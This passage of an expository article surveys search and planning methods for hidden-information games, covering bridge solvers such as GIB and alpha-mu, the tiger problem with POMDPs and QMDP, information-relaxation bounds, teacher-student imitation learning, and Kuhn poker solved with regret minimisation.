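Programs can save time by skipping branches that cannot affect the result. The standard technique, *alpha-beta pruning*, abandons a line of play when a player already has a better option earlier in the game. This is simple when values are numbers, because any two can be ranked. It is harder with lists of sets, since neither {S} nor {T} is better than the other. Ginsberg and Alan Jaffray proved that alpha-beta pruning still gives correct answers exactly when the values form a *distributive lattice*. Roughly, this means that the operations for the two sides obey the same algebraic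 rules as union and intersection. Ginsberg's lists do so once we delete every set contained in another.

With this pruning, GIB's exact solver could usually solve 32-card endings in about a minute. Earlier programs could solve only single-suit problems, with about 13 cards. But each further card multiplied the solver's running time by about 100, so GIB could not solve full deals this way.

### Building one good set at a time

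At the table, declarer needs only one card to play, and so only one good set. Ginsberg calls a set of layouts *achievable* if a single strategy wins in every member. GIB builds such a set from its sample of layouts in three steps:

1. It arranges the sampled layouts in some order and starts with an empty set.
2. It takes the next layout and checks whether a single strategy would win in that layout and in all those already in the set.
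3. If so, it adds the layout. If not, it leaves the layout out and goes on to the next.

The check in step 2 is much faster than computing the whole list of sets because, at each position, GIB only has to determine whether declarer can still win in every chosen layout that remains possible. It ignores all other layouts.

GIB ends with a set to which it can add no other sampled layout, but another set may be more probable. Suppose West has the queen in one sampled layout, East has it in the other five, and no line of play wins in both cases. If GIB considers the West layout first, it adds that layout and then has to reject the other five.

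GIB therefore moves the layouts it rejected forward in the order and tries again. This technique, called *squeaky wheel optimization*, comes from scheduling, where a planner gives higher priority to the tasks that fared worst in the last schedule. In the example, some of the five layouts move to the front, and GIB builds a set that contains all five. GIB repeats the process several times and keeps the best set.

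GIB also tries to avoid fitting its plan too closely to the sample. If the set contains layouts in which West has two or three hearts, and West has four in the next layout, GIB first looks for a plan that wins against every layout in which West has two, three or four hearts. If it finds none, it tries adding only the new layout to the set.

Line D works in 90% of layouts, wherever the queen is, so it covers about 45 layouts in a typical sample of 50. Line C followed by either finesse covers about 25. Unlike PIMC, GIB will choose D if its reordering finds the larger set. The method takes about one minute of computing per deal, and GIB uses it only as declarer. When defending, GIB uses ordinary sampling, since it usually has enough information about declarer's hand for the double-dummy assumption to be reasonable.

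### Large gains on problems, small gains in play

Frank and colleagues compared three methods on a large database of problems from an expert bridge text. Monte Carlo sampling solved 66% of them, vector minimaxing solved more, and payoff-reduction minimaxing solved the most, over 95%. Payoff-reduction minimaxing was accurate enough to reveal five errors in the text.

Ginsberg tested two versions of GIB on complete deals. Most came from Bridge Master, a graded collection of declarer problems. The rest came from *par contests*, in which players try to find the best line on specially composed deals. Bridge Baron, an older program, played the same deals.

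| Source | Deals | Bridge Baron | GIB with sampling | GIB with achievable sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Master level 1 | 36 | 16 | 31 | 36 |
| Bridge Master level 2 | 36 | 8 | 23 | 34 |
| Bridge Master level 3 | 36 | 2 | 12 | 34 |
| Bridge Master level 4 | 36 | 1 | 21 | 31 |
| Bridge Master level 5 | 36 | 4 | 13 | 28 |
| 1998 par contest | 12 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| 1990 par contest | 18 | 0 | 8 | 14 |

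On the 180 Bridge Master deals, achievable sets raised GIB's score from 100 to 163. Ginsberg scored generously, counting a line as correct unless it was clearly worse than another. The composers' solutions were the best available on 171 of the 180 deals. GIB's remaining mistakes came from an unrepresentative sample or from a reordering that missed the best set.

In extended matches between the two versions, however, achievable sets gained only about 0.1 IMPs a deal. Ginsberg considers this significant for a program that already played well. The gap between an average club player and an expert is about 1.5 IMPs a deal. The estimate is noisy because most of the differences in score came from bidding or defence. The standard deviation on one deal between two equal pairs is about 5.5 IMPs, so it would take about 12,000 deals for a true advantage of 0.1 to be two standard errors above zero.

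The two results are compatible because composed problems, unlike ordinary deals, are chosen to have one line that is better than some tempting alternative. Strategy fusion is likely to lose the contract on such deals.

### Looking a few cards ahead

In 2019, Cazenave and Ventos introduced αμ (alpha-mu), a search method that falls between PIMC and an exact solution. It searches a fixed number of declarer's plays ahead using Pareto fronts, then uses a double-dummy solver to find which of the sampled layouts declarer would win. Looking one play ahead is the same as PIMC. If the guess comes at declarer's next turn, looking two plays ahead is enough to show that line C wins only half the time. If declarer can put off the guess again, αμ has to look three plays ahead.

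The double-dummy solver always overestimates declarer's results under the best-defence model, so looking further ahead can turn wins into losses but never losses into wins. αμ can therefore stop considering a card as soon as another card wins against every set of layouts that the first one does. αμ finds the exact answer if it has enough time and uses every possible layout instead of a sample.

Cazenave and Ventos tested αμ as declarer in a contract for nine tricks without trumps, against defenders using PIMC. They chose 500 deals on which PIMC won between 30% and 70% of the time, because all programs get the same result on deals that are nearly always won or nearly always lost.

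| Cards left at the start | Layouts sampled | One play ahead (PIMC) | Two plays ahead | Three plays ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 20 | 60.2% | 63.0% | 62.0% |
| 52 | 40 | 62.4% | 62.4% | 63.2% |
| 36 | 20 | 46.4% | 47.8% | 48.2% |

The improvements are small, between 0 and 14 extra contracts out of 500, and some of the gain may be due to chance. On full deals, doubling PIMC's sample from 20 layouts to 40 gained 11 contracts, about as much as looking further ahead. αμ chose a different card from PIMC in only 1% to 3% of its decisions, even on these selected deals.

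αμ is also slower than PIMC. In these tests, PIMC took about 0.1 seconds per card, while αμ took 1.2 seconds to look three plays ahead, or 18.7 seconds without its shortcuts. *Optimizing αμ* (Cazenave, Legras and Ventos, 2021) reduces the time further by ignoring a layout once declarer has certainly lost it. With other shortcuts, this cut the time in that paper's tests from 3.0 seconds to 1.0 without changing any of the answers.

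### Partial repairs in other games

Other methods reduce strategy fusion without keeping lists of sets. *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search* explores a single game tree that all the sampled states share. In each round, it samples a state, follows promising moves down the tree, finishes the game with random moves and updates the average result of each move it used. Positions that the player cannot tell apart share averages, so the search ranks the moves the same way in all of them. But Arjonilla and colleagues point out that this is not guaranteed to remove strategy fusion entirely, because the search chooses which moves to explore using estimates that strategy fusion has already distorted.

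*A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026) found this kind of search weak at card play. At the largest search budget, it won 26% of games against an expert opponent, while a version that could see the hidden cards won 85%. According to the study, the 59-point gap is an upper limit on the value of seeing the cards. Seeing them also removes strategy fusion, so part of the gap may come from mistakes made by the search that couldn't see them.

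Arjonilla and colleagues propose *Extended PIMC* (EPIMC), which treats the hidden state as visible only after a set number of moves. It builds a small game from those first moves, uses average results from sampled states as the payoffs at the end, and solves the small game with one move for each information set. They prove that looking further ahead never increases the number of information sets with strategy fusion, and that looking to the end of a finite game reduces that number to zero.

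Arjonilla and colleagues found large gains in some games and none in others. In a small version of Dark Chess, where players see only the enemy pieces they could capture, EPIMC had 100 seconds of thinking time and its PIMC opponent had one. EPIMC won 45% of games when looking one move ahead, 65% with two and 80% with three. In Battleship and a two-player card game, looking further ahead made no difference. Arjonilla and colleagues expected this, because players in those games see most of each other's moves. The programs estimated results by playing random moves to the end, so the card-game result is little evidence of how PIMC would perform with an exact double-dummy solver.

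Reducing strategy fusion does not always improve play. In Dark Chess against a different opponent, EPIMC did worse with two moves than with one. EPIMC also does not solve non-locality.

*MAPLE* combines a shared tree with a neural network that evaluates positions. The program samples five possible states, follows the same moves in all of them and averages the network's evaluations. It was tested on Phantom Go and Dark Hex, two board games in which players cannot see the opponent's pieces. Against a fixed group of opponents, its win rate was 88% in Phantom Go and 82% in Dark Hex, compared with 59% and 68% for a similar program that used PIMC.

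Only some of this came from the shared tree. The new program also used a second network to pick the five most plausible states out of 50. Without that network, its win rate was 77% in Phantom Go but only 61% in Dark Hex, below the PIMC baseline. So in Dark Hex, choosing better states to sample mattered more than sharing a tree.

Bridge programs that use double-dummy analysis remain hard for general methods to beat. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested newly designed search players against WBridge5, a former world computer champion that uses PIMC. In the first of five runs, the new players won between 4% and 12% of the time, and searching up to 16 times as much did not steadily improve their results. Differences in bidding may explain part of the gap.

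### Replacing best defence with a model of the defenders

Li and colleagues show that the problem becomes much easier if declarer knows how the defenders will play. In their example with five layouts, suppose the defender plays the first card in layouts 1 and 2, the second card in layouts 4 and 5, and either card with equal chances in layout 3. Each layout has a starting weight of 1/5. Multiplying this by the chance of each card gives the weights after the defender plays:

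| | Layout 1 | Layout 2 | Layout 3 | Layout 4 | Layout 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first card | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 0 | 0 |
| After the second card | 0 | 0 | 1/10 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

Declarer always wins by playing to win in layouts 1, 2 and 3 after the first card, since they have all the remaining weight, and in layouts 3, 4 and 5 after the second card.

Non-locality disappears because the model fixes the probabilities at every position, whatever declarer plans to do elsewhere. Declarer can therefore choose the best card at each turn separately, and the calculation needs only one pass through the game tree.

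But the plan that always wins against this defender guarantees a win only one time in five under best defence. If the defender plays differently from the model, declarer could lose in every layout except layout 3. Li and colleagues therefore also consider cases where declarer has several possible models of the defenders, with or without probabilities for each, and cases where the defenders might not follow any of them.

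## Moves made to gain information

A declarer with a guess to make can often improve the odds by playing other suits first and watching what the defenders play. Bridge players call this a *discovery play*. Double-dummy analysis assigns no value to the information gained, because it treats all four hands as visible from the start.

### Counting the spades

In the earlier contract for 13 tricks, dummy had K J 10 7 of spades opposite declarer's A 9 8 6, and declarer could finesse against either defender for the queen. Cazenave and Ventos note that declarer should first play the nine winners in the other suits. If these show how many spades each defender has, declarer should finesse against the one with more. (Their text names the defender with fewer, which seems to be a slip.)

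| Division of the five missing spades | Frequency | Chance that the longer hand has the queen | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 67.8% | 60% | 40.7% |
| 4–1 | 28.3% | 80% | 22.6% |
| 5–0 | 3.9% | 100% | 3.9% |
| Total | | | 67.2% |

A full count therefore raises the chance of placing the queen correctly from 50% to about 67%. The chance of winning all four spade tricks rises by slightly more, from 52.8% to 72.9%. Declarer plays a high spade before finessing, which also catches a singleton queen in the shorter hand, so the contract can fail only if the spades divide 3–2.

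Declarer won't always get a full count on this deal. The defenders have seven cards in each of the other suits, and declarer learns the exact division after three rounds only if one defender runs out, which does not happen when the suit divides 4–3. A partial count still helps, though. If declarer knows only that West began with five hearts and East with two, West has eight vacant places and East has 11, so East has the queen 58% of the time.

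PIMC would also play the other suits first here, but it does so to put off the guess and gets the count as a by-product. Leading a heart keeps both finesses open and has a double-dummy score of 100%. Leading the ace of spades gives up the finesse against East, which lowers the score to about 66%. Ginsberg observes that this tendency to defer decisions can gather information inadvertently, though usually far less than a player could get by trying.

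The fault matters when a player must sacrifice something to get the information. Suppose, on another deal, that declarer can count the spades only by giving up an extra trick. The contract scores 620 if it makes, 650 with the extra trick, and −100 if it fails.

| Choice | PIMC score | Real expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Guess now (right 50% of the time) | 650 | 275 |
| Count first, then guess (right 67.2% of the time) | 620 | 384 |

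Perfect information Monte Carlo (PIMC) rejects the count to save 30 points, and gives up 109 on average, because its scores already include the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) for the later guess. If the count lost no points, it would raise the real chance of success by 17 percentage points and lower the remaining EVPI by the same amount, so PIMC's score would not change. PIMC therefore treats the count as a mistake if it loses any points at all.

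Ginsberg reviewed the errors that the sampling version of GIB made on the Bridge Master deals. Most were failures to combine several chances, but some were failures to gather information. Counts of double-dummy mistakes detect failures to gather information only indirectly. A player who omits a discovery play loses no tricks double dummy at that point, but is more likely to guess wrong later, and the wrong guess does count as a mistake.

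### Planning with beliefs

To value such moves correctly, a planner must track what it will know. The standard framework for this is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applies it to problems such as a robot finding its way around an office building. A POMDP specifies the possible states, the actions, the reward for each action in each state, and the probability that an action will change one state into another. It also specifies the observations the agent might make and how likely each is in each state.

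The agent keeps a belief state *b*, which gives a probability *b(s)* to each state *s*. After taking action *a* and observing *o*, it gives each state *s′* a new probability proportional to

P(*o* | *s′*, *a*) × sum over *s* of P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b(s)*

The sum predicts where the action has led, and the first factor applies Bayes' rule to the observation. In one of Kaelbling and colleagues' examples, a robot is in a row of four cells. The third cell is its goal, and the other three look alike. The robot starts with a probability of 1/3 for each of those three. It tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise takes it west, though it stays put if a wall is in the way. If it does not then see the goal, its probabilities for cells 1, 2 and 4 become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it tries east again and still does not see the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the robot can infer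 from not seeing the goal that it is probably at the east end.

The belief state contains everything in the agent's past that is relevant to its future. A planner can therefore treat the belief state as the position in an ordinary game in which nothing is hidden:

*V(b)* = max over *a* of [ expected reward of *a* + γ × average of *V* over the beliefs that might follow ]

γ is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The formula has no separate term for information. A move that reveals something leads to beliefs that let the agent choose better, and *V* is higher at those beliefs. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that most actions both change the world and reveal something about it, so a planner needs to weigh the two effects together.

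### The tiger problem

A well-known example has two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. Opening the door with the reward adds 10 to the agent's score, and opening the tiger's door subtracts 100. The agent can also listen, which subtracts 1 and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door and the game continues.

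At even odds, opening a door is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45, so the agent should listen. If it hears the tiger on the left, its probability that the tiger is there rises to 0.85. Opening the right door is then worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, still worse than the −1 for listening again. A second sound from the left raises the probability to 0.97, which makes opening the right door worth 6.7. A second sound from the right would return the agent to even odds.

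Kaelbling and colleagues found that the agent's best long-run plan is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. Without discounting, this earns about 1.08 per turn. Waiting for a lead of three is safer but slower and earns 0.98, while opening a door after a single sound loses 3.75 per turn. If listening is only 65% accurate, the agent should wait for a lead of five.

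The number of turns left also matters. With one turn left, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. With two left, it can always do at least as well by listening first, even when it is nearly certain. If it opened a door first, the tiger would move, and the agent's best last move would be to listen, even though it would have no turn left to act on what it heard.

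### A planner that expects to see everything next turn

Computing *V* for every belief is slow, so Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling proposed a shortcut called *QMDP* in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (1995). It computes the value of each action in each state, assuming the agent will see the state from the next turn onwards. Like PIMC, but in a more general setting, it then averages these values over the agent's current belief and picks the action with the highest average.

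One might expect QMDP never to listen, since it thinks the tiger will be visible next turn anyway. In fact it plays the standard tiger problem perfectly. Whatever the agent does now, QMDP expects the same future, in which it sees the tiger and collects 10 every turn. Only the payoff on the present turn can then affect its choice:

| Action | Payoff now at even odds | Payoff now when 97% sure |
|---|---|---|
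| Open the likelier door | −45 | 6.7 |
| Listen | −1 | −1 |
| Wait (if allowed) | 0 | 0 |

Without the last row, QMDP listens at even odds because listening loses the least reward on the way to the next turn. It opens a door when the probability that the door is safe exceeds 90%, which requires a lead of two, as in the best plan.

Suppose we add an action, "wait", that reveals nothing and has a reward of 0. QMDP chooses it over listening, which has a reward of −1. The next turn presents the same choice, so QMDP waits forever and earns nothing. This shows that it had chosen listening only as a way to delay, not for the information. The best plan does not change, because it takes into account that the agent will still be uncertain after waiting.

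Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, say that QMDP will not select listening even without a "wait" action, because an agent that could see the tiger would never listen. That does not follow from their formula. In their version of the problem, opening the right door gives a reward of 100, opening the wrong one gives 0, and listening gives −1 and is always accurate. If opening a door ends the game, QMDP values opening either door at 50 and listening at −1 + 100 = 99, so it selects listening.

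Their broader warning is sound, and another of their examples shows it better. A drone has to fly over a car hidden in a grid of nine cells. Moving to a neighbouring cell carries a penalty of 1, and climbing high enough to see the whole grid carries a penalty of 2. A planner that treats the car's location as known after its next action will never climb, because moving has the smaller penalty, even though the move may be in the wrong direction.

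Sutton and Barto remark in slides for *Reinforcement Learning* that QMDP can still work surprisingly well. It does so when the agent learns what it needs while doing things that are worth doing anyway.

Planners that track beliefs can also undervalue information if they estimate each action's value from random simulations. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) explains that listening helps only if the right actions follow it. In the tiger problem, listening and then opening a door at random is worth −46, which is worse than opening one at random immediately. A planner that estimates the value of listening from early simulations like these will spend its remaining time on other actions. It would find the right answer with unlimited time, whereas more computing cannot fix the faults in QMDP and PIMC.

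### Visible-card values as upper bounds

The value calculated with all cards visible is a poor guide to which move to make, but it is an upper bound on what any plan can earn when cards are hidden. This bound is useful because good plans for large problems usually come without proof of how close they are to the best plan. Simulating a plan shows what it earns, and the best plan must earn at least that much. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) notes that the leading methods typically give no upper bound on what the best plan could earn.

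*Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) describes how *hindsight optimisation* works. We sample everything that chance will decide, find the best actions for someone who knows all of it in advance, and average the results over many samples.

Suppose the tiger game ends when the agent opens a door, and that later rewards count in full. An agent that could see the tiger would earn 10. QMDP's assumption gives a tighter bound of 9, since at even odds the agent still has to pay to listen once. The plan of waiting for a lead of two really earns 4.0. Someone who knew only these figures could not tell whether a much better plan existed. (The best plan for this version waits for a lead of three and earns 5.2.)

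Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, showed how to tighten such bounds. The decision-maker may look at the hidden state but incurs a penalty for using what she sees. Brown and Smith (2022), in a review with the same main title, trace the idea to work on pricing stock options by Rogers (2002) and by Haugh and Kogan (2004), and warn that bounds without a penalty are often quite weak.

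The penalty can be negative in some states, in which case it is a refund. It has to average zero for every strategy that does not use the hidden information. The proof that the result is still an upper bound is then short:

1. Take the best strategy that does not peek. Its penalties average zero, so it earns the same as before, the hidden-state value.
2. A decision-maker who can peek is free to use this strategy too.
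3. Her best strategy, after penalties, therefore earns at least the hidden-state value.

### A penalty that closes the gap

In the earlier example, the declarer gives West a 0.7 chance of having the queen of spades, so the hidden-state value is 0.7 and the visible-card value is 1. For each finesse, we set the penalty in each layout to the finesse's payoff in that layout minus its average payoff.

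| | Payoff | Penalty | Payoff after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finesse against West, who has the queen | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Finesse against West, but East has the queen | 0 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| Finesse against East, but West has the queen | 0 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Finesse against East, who has the queen | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The penalties for finessing against West average 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, and so do those for finessing against East. After the penalties, a declarer who sees the queen in East's hand gets 0.3 for finessing against East and 0.7 for finessing against West, so she finesses against West, as she would have without seeing the queen. The bound falls from 1 to 0.7, which equals the hidden-state value.

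If we had charged only half of each penalty, she would have earned 0.85 when West has the queen and 0.65 when East has it. The average, 0.79, is too high, but it is still a valid bound and much closer than 1.

When there are several decisions to make, the ideal penalty at each turn is the amount by which the extra knowledge changes the expected value of the next position. *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties* (2019) describes this penalty as exactly cancelling the gain from foreknowledge, which leaves no reason to use it. The same penalties can help to choose a move. Applying them to the guess that line C postpones would lower C's PIMC score from 100% to its real value of 50%, and the program would then choose line D, even if D worked only 90% of the time.

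The ideal penalty depends on the true value of each position, which is what we were trying to find, so researchers use an estimate instead. A poor estimate loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it, because the penalties still average zero for anyone who does not peek. Desai, Farias and Moallemi, and also Brown and Haugh, showed that if the estimate is itself an upper bound of a certain kind, penalties built from it give a bound that is at least as tight. In *Information Relaxation Bounds for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, Haugh and Ruiz Lacedelli (2019) proved that several standard estimates for POMDPs are of this kind, as is an improved relative of QMDP that they introduced. In their tests on a robot in a maze and a shared communication channel, the method shrank the gap between the upper bound and the value of the best known plan by as much as 85%. The remaining gap for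 the maze was so small that they considered the problem essentially solved.

### Learning from a teacher who can see

Robots and other agents often learn in a simulator, where the full state is available. A common approach is to train a teacher that sees this state, then train a pupil that can't see it to copy the teacher. The pupil may never learn to look for the information it needs, because the teacher already has it.

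*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) uses a tiger problem to show how a pupil that copies a fully informed teacher can fail to learn to gather information. The reward is 1 for opening the right door and 0 for the wrong one, and listening reveals which is right but reduces the reward by 0.1. The teacher knows where the tiger is, so it always opens the right door and never listens. The pupil can't see the tiger, so to the pupil the teacher seems to open each door half the time. The pupil learns to do the same and gets 0.5 on average, while listening first would get 0.9.

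Copying the teacher can fail even when the pupil has no way to gather information. In a second example, the left and right doors are equally likely to be correct, and the reward for a correct choice is 2 on the left and 1 on the right. A pupil that copies the teacher again picks at random and gets 0.75 on average, while always choosing left would get 1.

QMDP gets both examples right. In the first, it assigns 0.9 to listening and 0.5 to a door. In the second, it assigns 1 to left and 0.5 to right. QMDP averages each action's value across the states, while the pupil averages only the teacher's choices, which do not show how much each choice mattered.

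*RAIL* (2026) shows that a pupil trained to copy a teacher will make some errors, however much it trains, whenever the teacher acts differently in situations that look the same to the pupil. The pupil can copy the teacher exactly if the teacher's choice depends only on what the pupil can also see. Small errors can also grow, because a pupil that makes one mistake may end up in situations that the teacher never had to handle.

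*Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) gives two simulated examples. In one, the teacher knows exactly where the boxes are and can finish the task without turning, but the student has a camera with a narrow view and must keep turning to find the next box. In the other, the agents cross a grid with obstacles. The teacher sees all eight neighbouring cells and walks straight to the goal, while the student has to face the way it is going because it sees only the three cells in front of it.

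One remedy is to let the pupil learn from rewards as well, and to rely on rewards alone where it cannot follow the teacher. Li, Xie and Lu object that this wastes much of what the teacher knows. They propose to hold the teacher back instead, by repeating four steps:

1. The teacher acts in the simulator and collects experience.
2. It improves its behaviour using the rewards and its knowledge of the state.
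3. The pupil learns to copy the improved teacher.
4. The teacher goes back to behaving as the pupil does, and the cycle starts again.

In the example with unequal doors, the teacher and the pupil both start by choosing at random. The teacher then shifts towards whichever door is correct, and shifts further when that is the left door, because its reward is larger. It might now choose left 70% of the time when left is correct and 40% of the time when the other door is. The pupil copies the average, 55%, and the teacher starts again from 55% in both cases. Repeating this leads the pupil to choose left every time. Li, Xie and Lu prove that, under suitable assumptions, each cycle improves the pupil just as learning directly from rewards would.

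Resetting the teacher also gives it a reason to listen, since on later turns it has to act as the pupil would. In practice, the teacher may stay slightly ahead but is penalised for moving too far from the pupil. The penalty resembles Brown, Smith and Sun's, but it depends on how much the teacher's behaviour differs from the pupil's rather than on how much the teacher gains from what it sees. The method outperformed existing ones on simulated robot control with noisy sensors and on tasks that require memory. RAIL also trains a teacher to suit its pupil, and reports a small gap between the two.

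The same problem arises when the pupil has all the information but has not looked closely enough. In *Look Before You LEAP* (2026), the teacher sees only the part of an image that contains the answer, while the pupil sees the whole image and cannot make out the detail. Copying the teacher's answers does not teach the pupil how to get a closer view, and one version of the training made it use its tools less. The pupil has to recognise when it needs a closer look, find where to look, and then answer as the teacher would. The method therefore combines the teacher's guidance with rewards for answers that can be checked.

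## When every player hides something

So far, declarer's opponents have either seen every card or played in a known way. In most card games, each player holds cards that the others can't see, and the others try to infer them from that player's moves. A move therefore changes what the opponents believe as well as the position on the table. The standard example is a poker game small enough to solve by hand.

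### Three cards and one bet

The mathematician Harold Kuhn published the game in 1950, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*. The pack contains only a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take one card, and the third card stays hidden. Player 1 can check (pass) or bet one chip. If she bets, player 2 must either call, by adding a chip of his own, or fold. If she checks, he can check or bet, and if he bets, she must call or fold. A player who folds loses one chip. Otherwise the player with the lower card loses one chip if nobody bet, or two if someone did.

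Nobody should fold a king or call with a jack, but the other choices are less obvious. Kuhn found every equilibrium of the game. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) lists the frequencies card by card, where player 1 may pick any α from 0 to 1/3:

| Decision | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 bets at the start | α | 0 | 3α |
| Player 1 calls after checking | 0 | 1/3 + α | 1 |
| Player 2 bets after a check | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
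| Player 2 calls a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

Betting with a jack is a bluff. Player 2 has only one equilibrium strategy: he bluffs with a third of his jacks and calls with a third of his queens. Player 1 has a range of equilibrium strategies, indexed by α, the share of her jacks she bluffs with. At α = 1/3, she bluffs with a third of her jacks and bets every king. At α = 0, she always checks. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) describes checking with a king as a trap.

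With these frequencies, the opponent can't gain by changing strategy. Suppose player 2 has the queen and player 1 bets. Folding loses 1. Player 1 bets kings three times as often as jacks, so the chance of a jack is 1/4. Calling wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king, so it also loses 1 on average.

Now suppose player 1 has the jack. Checking always loses 1. Betting loses 2 against a king. Against a queen, it loses 2 a third of the time and wins 1 otherwise, which averages 0. Betting therefore also loses 1 on average, so she is willing to mix the two.

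The next table shows player 1's average payoff in each deal when α = 0. The last column shows what she would get if both cards were face up.

| Player 1's card | Player 2's card | Cards hidden | Cards visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | 2/3 | 1 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 | −1 |
| King | Jack | 4/3 | 1 |
| King | Queen | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | −1/18 | 0 |

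The game is worth −1/18 of a chip per hand to player 1, whichever α she picks. Kuhn thought her disadvantage probably came from having to act first.

### Why visible cards rule out bluffing

When both cards are face up, the player with the lower card folds to any bet, so the player with the higher card always wins one chip. A bluff with the jack would lose two chips instead of one, because the opponent can see the jack and call. Bluffing does worse in every deal, so it also does worse on average, and PIMC can't discover it however many deals it samples.

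If player 2 never bluffed, player 1 could safely fold her queen whenever he bet, and he could guarantee no better than an average loss of 1/18 of a chip per hand. With bluffing he gains 1/18 on average, so bluffing is worth 1/9 of a chip per hand to him. The improvement comes from the hands where he has the king, because player 1 now calls some of his bets with her queen. When he has the jack, he loses 1 chip on average whether he bets or checks.

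Seeing the cards never hurts a single decision-maker. In this game, however, turning both cards face up lowers player 2's payoff from 1/18 to 0, because he can no longer hide his own card.

Kuhn also varied the size of the bet. If the opening stake is *a* and the bet is *b*, player 2 should bluff with a fraction *b*/(2*a* + *b*) of his jacks, as long as *b* is less than 2*a*. The fraction is 1/5 when the bet is half the stake and 1/3 when they are equal. If the bet is more than twice the stake, he should not bluff at all. When player 1 checks every hand, a bluff wins *a* from her queen but loses *a* + *b* to her king, which is worse on average than checking and losing *a*. For bets this large, the game is worth 0.

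### How mixing hides a card

Suppose player 1 has the queen and checks. To her, player 2 is equally likely to have the jack or the king. If he bets, the chance that he has the jack falls to 1/4. If he never bluffed, a bet would prove that he had the king. If he always bluffed, she would learn nothing from a bet, but she would call with every queen, and each of his bluffs would lose two chips. His best strategy is therefore to bluff only some of the time, which partly hides his card.

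A player can't hide cards from opponents who see everything. In the earlier example with five layouts, declarer could still gain by tossing a coin, but the coin only concealed what declarer would do next. In Kuhn's game, mixing works because the opponent has to infer the card from the bet, so a player who planned for an opponent who could see the card would never bluff.

Player 2 also has to plan for cards he doesn't have. In another case of non-locality, how often he can profitably bluff with a jack depends on how often he would bet with a king.

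### Why a position has no value of its own

In chess, a position is equally good for White however the players reached it, but in Kuhn's game a position's value can depend on how the players reached it. Suppose player 1 has bet with the jack and player 2 has the queen. Player 1 wins 1 if player 2 folds and loses 2 if he calls. Player 2 should call if he thinks the chance that player 1 has the jack is above 1/4.

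If she always bets with a king and bluffs with fewer than a third of her jacks, he should fold, and the position is worth 1. If she bluffs with more than a third, he should call, and the position is worth −2. The cards and bets are the same in both cases, so the value depends on how often she bluffs, even though she has already bluffed in this deal.

Hidden information breaks the usual way of searching a game, which is to look a few moves ahead and then estimate the value of each position. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) shows this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2 points instead of 1 if either player chose scissors. In equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%, which makes each choice worth exactly 0. A program that looks one move ahead therefore finds three equal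 values, which give it no basis for choosing the right mixture over rock every time. If it always played rock, an opponent who noticed could win every game by playing paper.

The zeros are correct only if the opponent's strategy stays fixed. Brown, Sandholm and Amos therefore let the opponent choose among several strategies at the point where the search stops. The opponent must make the same choice in all positions that look alike to him. Their poker program gave the opponent fewer than ten strategies to choose from, and it beat two earlier top programs while running on a four-core processor.

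*Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) points out that values also depend on what each player believes about the others' beliefs, and so on. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, described this as "asking yourself what is the other man going to think I mean to do".

### Learning from regret

Programs can find equilibrium frequencies by playing against themselves. The standard method is *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding*. The program repeats three steps:

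1. For each move in each information set, it works out how much better it would have done by always making that move there. This is its *regret* for the move, which is negative if the move would have done worse.
2. It weights the regret by the chance that the deal and the opponent's moves would lead to that information set, and adds the result to a running total.
3. In the next round, it makes each move in proportion to its total regret, ignoring negative totals. If no total is positive, it chooses evenly.

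Suppose both players in Kuhn's game start by choosing at random. Player 1's jack then loses 0.5 on average if she bets. If she checks, it loses 1.25, because she sometimes calls a bet by mistake later. In round 2, she bets with every jack. But player 2 has meanwhile switched to calling with every queen, so these bets lose 2, while checking would have lost 1. In round 3, she bets with 37.5% of her jacks.

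The frequencies may keep swinging, but their average over all the rounds approaches an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game. The bound on the error halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. Strategy fusion can't occur, because the program stores only one set of frequencies for each information set.

Even with fixed bet sizes, two-player Texas hold'em has about 10¹³ information sets, and plain CFR would need 523 terabytes to store its totals. To save memory, programs group similar hands and play them all the same way, which loses some distinctions. Fu and colleagues give the example of two hands that each contain a pair, though only one hand could also become a straight flush. Their method instead gives each hand its own blend of a few shared strategies. With the same amount of memory, it approached equilibrium faster than grouping did.

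### Searching over shared beliefs

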